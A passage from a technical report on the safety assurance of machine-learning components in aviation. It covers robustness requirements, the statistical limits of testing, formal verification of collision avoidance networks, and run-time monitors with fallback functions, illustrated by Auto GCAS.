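The scoring method's more basic weakness is that strong results in one area can compensate for failure in another. If Air Sight had scored zero for quality assurance, its total would have fallen to 64.2, which the scheme still calls "limited" rather than "insufficient". In a safety case, good test results cannot make up for an inability to detect that the model has become unreliable. A summary score may help a developer find weak areas, but each essential claim needs its own minimum.

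### Faults to look for in the evidence

A developer who defines the operational design domain after collecting the data can make any data set look complete. Suppose a company films runways at three airports in summer, with the sun always at least 20 degrees above the horizon. It then writes "sun above 20 degrees" into the domain and reports full coverage, even though the airline intends to fly on winter afternoons, when the sun is often lower.

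A reviewer can find this fault by tracing each limit back to the concept of operations and comparing the dates of the documents. Werner and colleagues say it is unclear whether EASA would accept a domain derived from collected data, and they use existing data only to look for parameters they may have missed. But their table has a related problem, because they would fill in most of the distributions once the data exist. If those distributions just describe the data set, comparing the data with them proves nothing.

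Narrowing the domain late in development is acceptable if the operation changes to match. In the runway example, the company would have to tell the airline not to use the system when the sun is below 20 degrees, and the safety case would have to show how pilots will know when that is.

Reviewers should also check that every document uses the same domain. The two DLR studies describe closely related vertical collision avoidance functions, but one allows altitude differences of up to 10,000 feet and the other only 1,500, and their limits on vertical rate also differ. Across altitude difference, vertical rate and time together, the smaller domain covers only about 6% of the larger one. Much of the remainder may be harmless, and Stefani and colleagues say they chose their numbers to demonstrate a method. In a real safety case, however, a test report based on the smaller domain would provide no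 evidence for most of the larger one.

A table of separate ranges can also hide gaps. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format cannot express a rule such as "above this speed only under instrument flight rules". The format permits every combination of the listed values, including some for which the developer may have no data. The reviewer should pick a few extreme but possible combinations and ask for the test results for them.

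The reviewer should examine the history of the requirements just as closely. If a developer required a model to detect 95% of aircraft, measured 93% and then lowered the requirement to 92%, the final report will show a pass. The lower figure may be justified, but only if the safety assessment still holds with it. The reviewer should also confirm that the tested model is the one on the aircraft, since retraining the same network on the same data can produce different weights and different errors.

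## Testing and proving robustness

A test set that represents normal operation shows how often a model is right in those conditions, but much less about how it behaves when the sun shines into the camera, a sensor reading is slightly wrong or an aircraft does something unusual. A robust model keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs are disturbed, unusual or at the edge of the operational design domain. Developers can test for robustness, and for some small networks they can also prove it mathematically.

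### What robustness means

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the European Union AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify what robustness means or how to assess it, leaving the detail to technical standards. A draft ISO/IEC standard on neural networks treats robustness as one part of reliability.

Mathematicians have a more exact definition. Let f be the model, x an input, ε the size of a disturbance and S(x) the set of outputs that are acceptable for x. The model is locally robust at x if

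f(x′) ∈ S(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the disturbed input and the original one. A common measure of this distance is the largest change in any single number in the input. With ε = 0.01, every number may then change at once by up to 0.01.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a strict version of robustness, in which a disturbance to the input must not change the model's answer. They examined five inputs to a collision avoidance network. At one input, a disturbance of at most 0.05 could change the advice, but no disturbance of up to 0.025 could. At another, no disturbance of up to 0.1 could change it. A proof of robustness at one input is therefore weak evidence of robustness at another.

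The strict version cannot hold everywhere, because a network that advises "climb" in some situations and "descend" in others has to switch somewhere, and near that point a tiny disturbance changes the advice. This is harmless if both manoeuvres are safe there. A model can also pass the strict test by giving the same wrong answer for every disturbance. The developer should therefore choose S(x) based on which outputs are safe, regardless of the model's original answer.

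EASA's guidance distinguishes two kinds of stability from robustness. The training process is stable if small changes in the training data or the random starting weights do not produce a very different model. The trained model should also be stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole operational design domain. Model stability in this sense is close to what mathematicians call local robustness. EASA reserves "robustness" for adverse conditions, which include snow and fog within the domain, inputs from outside it, and "adversarial" inputs that somebody has searched for because they cause the model to make errors.

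### A requirement that can pass or fail

A usable robustness requirement states the disturbance, its largest size, the inputs to which it applies and the acceptable outputs. For example, a vertical collision avoidance network might be required never to advise a manoeuvre towards the other aircraft in any encounter in the domain, with errors of up to 50 feet in the altitude difference and 100 feet per minute in each vertical rate (illustrative numbers). A single counterexample would show that the network fails this requirement, whereas no test result would clearly violate "The model shall be robust to glare".

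A limit on how much each input value may change does not describe many real disturbances, such as glare, which changes some pixels greatly and others not at all. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) distinguishes disturbances to pixels, objects, scenes and scenarios, among other levels. A requirement for glare could give the sun's height and its angle to the camera, and a requirement for dirt could give the share of the lens that it covers. For unusual traffic, the developer has to describe events, such as two aircraft flying in close formation or an arriving aircraft suddenly breaking off its approach.

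The project also had a target for software that transcribes controllers' spoken instructions, which was a word error rate of no more than 10% whatever the noise, accent or speed of speech. A test can clearly show that the software has missed this target, but the target counts all words equally. A transcript that turns "left" into "right" could be far more dangerous than one that drops a greeting. A safety requirement would need a separate limit on errors that change an instruction.

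The requirement has to be stricter when no person will catch the failure, and lowering the permitted failure rate is only part of the change.

| Part of the requirement | If a person will reliably catch the failure | If nobody will catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | Those for which trials have shown recovery | The worst combinations that the domain allows |
| Acceptable outputs | Safe outputs and unmistakably wrong ones | Only outputs that are safe to act on |
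| Duration of a wrong output | Short enough to leave the person time to respond | Short enough that the aircraft stays safe without any response |
| Permitted failure rate | With credit for human recovery | Without credit |

The second row usually changes the design most. A camera-based traffic display that goes blank in heavy glare may be acceptable if the pilot will look out of the window instead. If the same camera steers an aircraft with nobody watching, a blank output is a failure unless another part of the system handles it safely.

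### How much testing can show

Suppose that a component runs for n hours without a failure. The highest failure probability per hour, p, that is consistent with this record at 95% confidence comes from the formula used for the trials with controllers:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is almost equal to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, ten test aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

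| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time with ten aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100,000 years |

A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer then retrains the model to correct the fault, the earlier hours were flown with a different model, so strictly the count has to start again.

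The test hours must also match real operation. Suppose low sun accounts for 1% of flying time. A representative test of 300,000 hours then contains 3,000 hours of low sun, which can show only that the failure rate in low sun is below 10⁻³ per hour. The test can support an overall average of 10⁻⁵ per hour, but it is weak evidence for an airline that mostly flies west in the evening.

The classic argument that testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates is associated with Butler and Finelli and with Littlewood and Strigini. Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* applies this argument to aircraft. All the aircraft of one type may together fly about 10⁹ hours in their lifetime, while a test programme can cover about 10⁵. Rushby estimates that a system that has run for 10⁵ hours without a failure has about a 50% chance of running another 10⁵ without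 one, and almost no chance of running 10⁹.

These figures follow from a simple model. If every failure probability between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before the test, the chance of surviving m more hours after n good ones is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

With n and m both equal to 10⁵, this is one half. With m = 10⁹, it is about one in 10,000.

Conventional software nevertheless enters service, because regulators do not rely on testing alone. They also have the evidence from its development. Let p₀ be the probability that the software contains no fault at all, and q the chance per hour that a faulty version fails. Then

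P(no failure in n hours) = p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − q)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but p₀ stays the same. If careful development and review justify 90% confidence that there is no fault, the software has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long the fleet flies. At that confidence, one aircraft type in ten would still have a fault, so some operating experience is needed as well. Rushby reports a result, which he credits to Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues, that a useful prediction needs a failure-free record about a tenth as long as the period it covers. A new type can build this record gradually, starting with a few aircraft and a prediction for only the first six months. The record then grows with the fleet.

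This reasoning fits trained models badly. Confidence that software has no faults comes from checking its design against written requirements, and Rushby points out that for a learned function only the training data is available. For many networks p₀ is known to be zero. A sign detector that may miss one image in ten, for example, certainly has faults, so the argument has to rest on how rarely they matter.

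Simulation can supply far more test hours than flying, but the results hold only for the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out a reflection from wet concrete that causes a camera error once in 10 million hours (an illustrative rate), three billion simulated hours would not reveal the problem. The real failure rate would still be 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Simulation is most useful for finding faults and comparing designs.

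### The collision avoidance table

Developers can overcome these limits if they can check every input. The best-studied example is the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xa for large crewed aircraft and ACAS Xu for drones.

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of scores. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain the calculation with two simplified open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. A computer divides all possible encounters into a finite grid of situations. For each situation s and each possible piece of advice a, it calculates

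Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

R is the immediate reward, which is strongly negative for a near collision and slightly negative for disturbing the pilot. P is the probability that situation s′ follows one second later. The maximum is over the advice a′ available then, and γ makes later rewards count a little less. The computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle. In flight, the system finds the current situation in the table and gives the advice with the highest score.

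The tables of scores are difficult to fit in an aircraft computer's memory. VerticalCAS has 65 altitude differences, 39 vertical rates for each aircraft, 41 time values and nine possible pieces of previous advice, which makes about 36 million situations with nine scores each. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the full calculation for ACAS X fills hundreds of gigabytes, and even a version of the ACAS Xu table made about 180 times smaller takes more than two gigabytes. A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

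Julian and Kochenderfer used neural networks to reduce the VerticalCAS table from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes. They penalised errors at least 40 times as heavily if those errors could change the advice. The networks still gave different advice from the table in about 5% of situations. Some of these differences are harmless, but an average cannot show which ones.

### Proofs about single answers

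Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that can prove statements about every input in a region. They applied it to 45 networks from an early ACAS Xu prototype. Each network had 300 hidden units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which case applies to each unit would reduce the network to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, far too many to try.

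Reluplex looks for an input that would break the desired property. It starts with a trial solution in which some units may violate their own rule, repairs the violations one by one, and tries both cases for a unit only when repeated repairs fail. Any input it finds that breaks the property is a counterexample, and ruling out all such inputs proves the property.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time for 4 |
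| With another aircraft directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested, in two versions |
| With a nearby aircraft approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Out of time for the one network tested |
| With a large vertical separation and earlier advice to turn weakly left, the network repeats that advice or advises "clear of conflict" | Violated by the one network tested |

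The violation in the last row confirmed a disagreement with the table that simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but reviewers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. A counterexample can therefore result from a badly written requirement as well as from a fault in the network.

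Reluplex also rounds numbers as it calculates. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors but could not guarantee that every proof is sound. A safety case that relies on such a proof needs evidence that the tool is reliable, or an independent check of its result.

### Proofs about whole encounters

A collision avoidance system gives advice every second, and the aircraft moves in between. Each piece of advice can look sensible while the sequence leads to a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore combined the neural network that gives the advice with equations of motion for the aircraft.

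Researchers divided the VerticalCAS encounters into 653,600 small cells and used a verification program to list every piece of advice the network could give in each cell. This took 52.5 million checks and about five and a half hours of processor time. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, repeated the step, and looked for any route to a near collision, meaning the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. If the method finds no such route, the system is safe under the stated assumptions. If it does find one, the result may be a false alarm, because the method includes some routes that real aircraft could not follow.

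VerticalCAS was proved safe when the other aircraft flies level and the pilot responds at once with roughly the expected acceleration. The proof held for accelerations within 5 feet per second squared of the expected value. At that limit, the guaranteed vertical separation was 101 feet, one foot more than the threshold for a near collision. The proof failed when the allowed deviation was raised to 6 feet per second squared.

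A three-second delay by the pilot also made near collisions reachable, because the pilot was still following old advice when the network reversed it, and the reversals continued. Julian and Kochenderfer solved this by preventing a second reversal. In HorizontalCAS, position errors of up to 5% prevented a proof for a similar reason, because in many cells the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn. Either turn may be safe alone, but an aircraft that alternates between them flies straight on. A robustness requirement therefore has to cover sequences of outputs as well as individual ones.

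Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the original ACAS Xu networks safe for whole encounters. They built on an idea in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021). If the system rounds its inputs to a finite grid before passing them to the network, a computer can run the network on every possible input, so the method hardly depends on the network's size and layout.

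Bak and Tran started from every possible near collision and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead to it. They made the task easy for the system by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed instructions immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. Their program still found near collisions, usually in less than a minute, and these also occurred when they ran the original networks without rounding.

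In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster aircraft behind it, and the networks turned it back into danger. Before another near collision, the advice changed suddenly as the other aircraft's bearing passed from −180° to 180°. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of a scale. Proofs that these networks had several sensible properties had not ruled out such failures.

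Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), speeds that few drones reach. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found another near collision in the original networks.

They also tested how well random simulation finds near collisions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, the batch size earlier researchers had used to evaluate the system. When the two aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch found about 17 near collisions. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07 per batch, so a single batch would have had roughly a 93% chance of finding none. Random simulation also never found near collisions at the higher speeds where the backward search did. In the same-altitude encounters, the fastest aircraft in a near collision was flying at 452 feet per second in the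 random simulations and 882 in the backward search.

### Safety Nets

A Safety Net stores a correction for every table entry that the network gets wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and uses the correction stored for that point, if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a 2026 study by DLR researchers, tried many network designs on the two open-source systems. The best had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each. These are the results for the final designs (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte):

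| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per answer on a workstation processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

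With the corrections, both systems agree with the table at every grid point. The researchers could train and test on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake, because the data contain every input the system will ever use. They could also train each network five times and keep the best, because testing every input rules out a good result due to chance.

The study's comparison overstates the memory savings. It sets its totals against the 4,096 MiB needed for a table-based ACAS X, but the open-source score tables are smaller, at 1.22 gigabytes for VerticalCAS and 40.6 megabytes for HorizontalCAS according to Julian and Kochenderfer. These Safety Nets also reproduce only the best advice, without the scores. A table of the best advice, with one byte per situation, would take about 35 MiB for VerticalCAS and 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS, less than the Safety Net for each. The study estimates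 that more compact storage would cut the VerticalCAS Safety Net's total to about 20 MiB. ACAS X also uses the scores to choose advice when several aircraft are nearby, so a real system could not simply discard them.

The study is better read as a demonstration of the method, because its HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A comparable grid for the full range would have about 1.2 billion situations instead of 53,792 for each network. Compression would be far more valuable at that scale, but the study does not show how many corrections it would need.

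A Safety Net works only if every input has a trusted correct answer, the inputs form a grid small enough to check completely, and the network makes few enough mistakes to store them all. The system must also detect inputs outside the grid.

Even then, the guarantee covers only agreement with the table at the grid points. The VerticalCAS grid points are 25 feet apart for altitude differences of less than 100 feet, but 1,000 feet apart above 4,000 feet, so rounding can shift the input by up to 500 feet. In 2021, Damour and colleagues built an earlier Safety Net with a stronger guarantee because they checked whole regions between grid points, but they covered only one time value and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

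The DLR researchers' exhaustive check does not establish robustness to sensor errors, although they argue that it also meets EASA's objectives for stability and robustness. If a wrong altitude moves the input to a neighbouring grid point, the Safety Net returns the table's advice for the wrong situation. The check also cannot detect flaws in the table itself. A safety case for such a system therefore needs a separate proof or analysis of whole encounters that includes realistic sensor errors and pilot delays.

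### Why camera images are harder

A camera system has too many possible inputs to test them all. A greyscale image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. Rounding the brightness to two levels would still leave about 10^3,010 versions, and could erase the object the system is looking for.

The collision avoidance table defines the right advice for every situation, but no table or formula defines which images contain a runway, so the developer of a runway detection network depends on labels made by people. The developer can store corrections for images that the network got wrong, but an aircraft's camera will almost never capture exactly the same image again.

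Local robustness also describes real changes to images poorly. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and haze mixes every pixel half and half with white, a black pixel changes by 0.5. The developer would have to set ε to at least 0.5 to include this haze, but that would also allow disturbances that turn the whole image a uniform grey. No model can find a runway in such an image, so no useful model could meet the requirement. An ε small enough to keep the runway visible in every disturbed image would exclude the haze from the proof.

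A better method is to describe the disturbance itself. For haze of strength α, a simple formula is

x(α) = (1 − α) x + α,

applied to each pixel. The developer can then try to prove that the network still finds the runway in a given image for every α from 0 to 0.5. The proof covers one image and one formula. Real haze is thicker over the far end of the runway than over the near end, so the developer also has to show that the formula is realistic.

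To extend the result to other images, the developer must again use statistics. If such proofs succeed for 3,000 independent images that represent real operation, the rule of three shows only that the network is robust for at least 99.9% of images, at 95% confidence. The proofs may also be slow. Reluplex needed about four hours to prove robustness to disturbances of up to 0.1 for one input to a network with only 300 hidden units, and networks that process images are usually far larger.

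EASA considers formal methods promising but says they currently appear limited to local evaluations. It suggests using them to search for inputs that make the model fail, which the developer can add to the training data. This is a sensible use for a camera system, since each counterexample is a real fault even if the search misses others. A failure rate for the whole domain still has to come from tests on independent encounters, and if the target is too strict to verify by testing, the developer needs protection outside the network.

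## Building recovery into the machine

Run-time assurance can protect against failures from which a person may not be able to recover. A monitor checks the AI component while it is working, and a simpler fallback function takes control when the monitor detects danger. Together they handle the recovery for which a safety case would otherwise rely on a pilot or controller.

### How control passes to the fallback

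The system repeats the same cycle, often many times a second:

1. The AI component proposes an action, such as a turn to the left.
2. The monitor checks whether the action would keep the aircraft safe.
3. If it would, a switch passes the action on to the flight controls. If not, the switch gives control to the fallback function.
4. The fallback function flies a simple manoeuvre that brings the aircraft to a safe state, meaning one that it can maintain without the AI component.

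Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces to work by Sha in 2001. The developer verifies the monitor, the switch and the fallback function by conventional methods, but the AI component can remain only partly verified. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this verification gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that developers need not repeat it when they change that controller. They also warn that developers using run-time assurance still need some confidence in the main controller. A retrained model that makes more errors will trigger the fallback more often, so the developer still has to measure its error rate.

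ASTM International based F3269, the first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, on the Simplex architecture. The standard allows several fallback functions side by side, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. A second version also allows designs that slightly adjust an unsafe command instead of switching to another controller.

A system with several fallback functions needs an order of priority for them. Suppose an aircraft is about to hit a hill and is also close to a no-fly zone. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may clear the hill but enter the zone. A single function that considers both dangers could choose a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more to develop and verify.

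The designer also has to decide when the AI component gets control back. If this happens as soon as the aircraft is within limits, the same error may push the aircraft out again, and control may alternate rapidly between the AI component and the fallback. Many designs therefore keep the fallback in control until a stated condition is met, such as a flight path clear of terrain. Some leave the decision to a person. If nobody is available, a machine must be able to check the condition.

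### When the switch must happen

The switch must happen while the fallback can still keep the system safe. A monitor that waited for an actual violation would always act too late. For example, a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall, has not yet hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

For an aircraft descending towards the ground, the height needed to stop the descent is

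h = vτ + v² ÷ 2a,

where v is the rate of descent, a is the upward acceleration that the fallback can produce, and τ is the delay between the monitor's measurement and the aircraft's response. Suppose that the aircraft descends at 100 feet per second, the fallback can produce 16 feet per second squared, and the delay is one second (illustrative numbers). The aircraft then needs

100 + 10,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 413 feet.

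At twice the rate of descent, it needs 1,450 feet, so a monitor that always switched at 500 feet would save only the slower aircraft.

Developers can calculate the safe combinations of height, speed and other quantities in advance and store them. This leaves little for the aircraft's computer to do, but the calculation becomes impractical when there are many quantities. The alternative is to check each action during flight. Before accepting an action, the monitor calculates where the aircraft would be one step later and simulates the fallback manoeuvre from that point. It accepts the action only if the simulated manoeuvre stays safe throughout and ends in a safe state. Otherwise, the fallback takes over at once, from a position where the previous check found that the manoeuvre would be safe.

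With this method, the fallback function does not have to find a good escape every time. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which an unverified function, such as a neural network, proposes escapes. The monitor checks each proposal, and if no new one is safe, the aircraft follows the last safe one. The developer must verify the monitor's simulation instead of the function that proposes escapes. The simulation has to allow for wind, sensor errors and differences between the real aircraft and the simulated one, and these uncertainties grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

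### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitors compare the AI component's output with physical limits. Take the network that estimates an aircraft's stopping distance. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and brakes at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared (illustrative numbers) cannot stop in less than

70² ÷ (2 × 3.5) = 700 metres.

The monitor can reject any estimate below 700 metres, and a developer can easily show that it always will. But suppose the runway is wet, the aircraft needs 1,500 metres, and the network's estimate is 1,000. The monitor accepts this estimate because it is physically possible. A stricter check would have to account for the runway's condition, and would start to turn into the full calculation the network was meant to replace.

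Checks against physical limits are even less useful when a camera system fails to report an aircraft. An empty sky is physically possible, so a monitor that receives only the system's output cannot detect the omission.

Other monitors measure how much an input differs from the training data, and reject the AI component's answer if the difference is too great. Such a monitor may flag an image of a snow-covered runway if the training images contained no snow. However, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that many of these monitors are themselves trained models, so the developer has a second AI component to assure.

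The network can also handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and make errors on familiar ones. The sign detector described earlier missed 60% of images in low sun. If its training data included plenty of low sun, the monitor would treat those images as familiar and accept the network's answers. Fenn and colleagues consider errors on apparently normal inputs especially difficult to monitor, because they come from surprises nobody could specify in advance.

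Some networks give a confidence value with each answer, and a monitor can reject answers with low confidence. This helps with ordinary ambiguity, such as a distant or blurred sign. But as *GURU* points out, confidence values become less reliable when operating conditions move away from the training data, which is when their reliability matters most.

If the developer knows which conditions cause failures, the monitor can check for them directly, without using the camera. An aircraft's computer can calculate the sun's direction from the time and the aircraft's position and heading, and switch the sign detector off when the sun is low. In the earlier example, the system overlooked about one sign in 150, almost always in low sun. In the remaining 99% of encounters, it would overlook about one in 2 million if the images were otherwise independent. They are not, so the real improvement would be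 smaller, but probably still large. With the detector off in low sun, the aircraft must either have another way to detect signs or not taxi in those conditions.

### When the monitor fails for the same reason

Suppose that an AI component makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor misses one error in 1,000 (illustrative numbers). If the two fail independently, the rate of undetected errors is

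10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

Now suppose that a tenth of the AI component's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor. For example, glare may hide an obstacle from a camera that serves them both. The monitor misses all of these errors and one in 1,000 of the others, so the rate becomes

10⁻⁴ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is 100 times worse. The next table shows how the undetected error rate per hour depends on the share of errors with a common cause.

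| Share of AI errors that also blind the monitor | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the others | Monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

If 1% of the AI component's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, making the monitor ten times better at catching the other errors barely changes how many get through. The developer would do better to spend the money on separating the monitor from the AI component.

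Besides glare, the AI component and its monitor could both fail because they share a processor, a power supply or a faulty map, or because both specifications omit the same hazard. *GURU* reports that faults shared by identical copies of a program are the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the established defence is to use different designs. Fenn and colleagues warn against giving the monitor images that the AI component's software has processed. A fault in that software would affect both, and the developer would have to assure the software to the same level as the monitor.

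A separate sensor makes the monitor more independent but may perform worse. The AI component normally has the best camera, so a monitor with a cheaper one may miss obstacles or report ones that are not there. A different kind of sensor is often a better choice. Glare does not affect radar, for example, though radar has its own weaknesses.

Multiplying two failure rates also does not avoid the limits of testing. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one error in 1,000, a developer needs to see it catch about 3,000 independent AI errors without a miss. At one error per 10,000 hours, collecting that many in normal operation would take 30 million hours, as long as demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly.

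The developer can provoke errors in a simulator or search for inputs that cause them, which is much faster than waiting for errors in service. But a monitor that catches provoked errors may miss the ones that occur in service, unless they have similar causes. A monitor based on physical limits has an advantage because the developer can prove which outputs it rejects, but the developer still needs evidence of how many dangerous errors lie outside those limits.

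### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm makes the system abandon an AI component that was working correctly. Suppose that a monitor checks ten outputs a second, or 36,000 an hour, and wrongly rejects one in a million (illustrative numbers). It then triggers

36,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.036 needless handovers per hour,

or one about every 28 hours. If the AI component makes a real error only once in 10,000 hours, there will be 360 false alarms for every real one.

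Handing over carries a risk too. An abrupt climb may injure a passenger or bring the aircraft close to other traffic. If one handover in 10,000 ends in an accident (again illustrative), the false alarms cause accidents at a rate of

0.036 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Even if the monitor never misses a real error, this rate is 36 times the 10⁻⁷ it was supposed to achieve. A safety case therefore has to set a limit on false alarms and include the accidents that the protection itself may cause.

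The designer can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious outputs in a row before the switch acts. But an aircraft descending at 100 feet per second loses another 50 feet for every half second of waiting, so the monitor's limits have to leave more height for the recovery.

Trained monitors may produce many false alarms, because unusual events are not always dangerous. *AI/ML Assurance*, a set of slides by Brat, Ellis and Brandt from NASA's System-Wide Safety project, gives early results for algorithms that search flight data for unusual events. The algorithms detected 11 safety events and produced 35 false alarms. An analyst can discard the false alarms, but an automatic switch would have acted on all 46 alerts.

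### No place to stop

A car can usually stop, and then it needs no further control. A helicopter or a drone that takes off vertically can similarly land if there is a clear place below. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a loiter circle as a safe state for aeroplanes, in which the aircraft circles in airspace known to be clear.

A loiter circle is safe only while the aircraft has working controls, enough fuel, and airspace clear of weather and traffic. If it has fuel for 45 minutes, for example, there are at most 45 minutes for someone to take over or for a machine to land it. Only an aircraft on the ground can stay safe indefinitely, so when human recovery is not assured, the fallback must be able to land the aircraft.

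A full sector of airspace has no immediate safe state either. Suppose a tool for separating traffic fails when 20 aircraft are in the sector, and each needs up to 15 minutes to cross it (illustrative numbers). Even if the provider immediately stops other aircraft from entering, the sector may still take 15 minutes to empty. As calculated earlier, two aircraft flying towards each other can close 32 nautical miles in two minutes. The 20 aircraft also can't all start circling where they are, because the circles could overlap.

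The fallback for such a tool therefore has to keep separating aircraft. It could be a conventional program that predicts each aircraft's position from its speed and direction and leaves wider margins than the AI component does. It should run all the time, so it already has current tracks when the AI component fails. Contingency procedures should cover what the controllers do after the handover.

For a tool that only supplies information, the fallback can be a cautious value instead of a manoeuvre. When the landing-time model from the earlier example is uncertain, the system could show the earliest time the aircraft could land. If the aircraft is 6 nautical miles from the runway and cannot exceed 200 knots over the ground (illustrative numbers), the earliest landing is 108 seconds away. A controller who uses that time will not release a departure into too short a gap.

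The same value could be dangerous for a different task. If the controller uses it to judge when the runway will be free, the estimate may be too early, and the next arrival may come in too close behind. Fenn and colleagues accept this kind of fallback in principle only if somebody can establish the safe value independently, and here each task needs a different safe value.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, protects F-16 pilots who are about to fly into the ground. It contains no AI component, but it is an example of run-time assurance with a human pilot as the main controller. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

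In May 2016, less than two years after Auto GCAS entered service, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned of the low altitude, and an instructor in another aircraft told the student three times by radio to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Warnings could not have prevented a crash, because nobody on board could respond.

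The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study of what they would tolerate, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded from the results that pilots would not object to a recovery that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Auto GCAS therefore has to act within that 1.5-second window.

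If nobody is on board, the designer can let the fallback act earlier, because it will not annoy a pilot. Auto GCAS is also required not to start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on fails. This rule makes sense while a healthy pilot is flying, but it would leave an AI component with no protection. When an AI component is flying, the loss of the monitor should therefore trigger the fallback.

Test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more when they knew it was 98% reliable. If that means it fails in two emergencies out of 100, it is an excellent backup for a pilot who rarely needs it. It would be much less adequate as the only protection against an AI component that makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, because the accident rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour even if every error were detected.

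### Garmin Autoland

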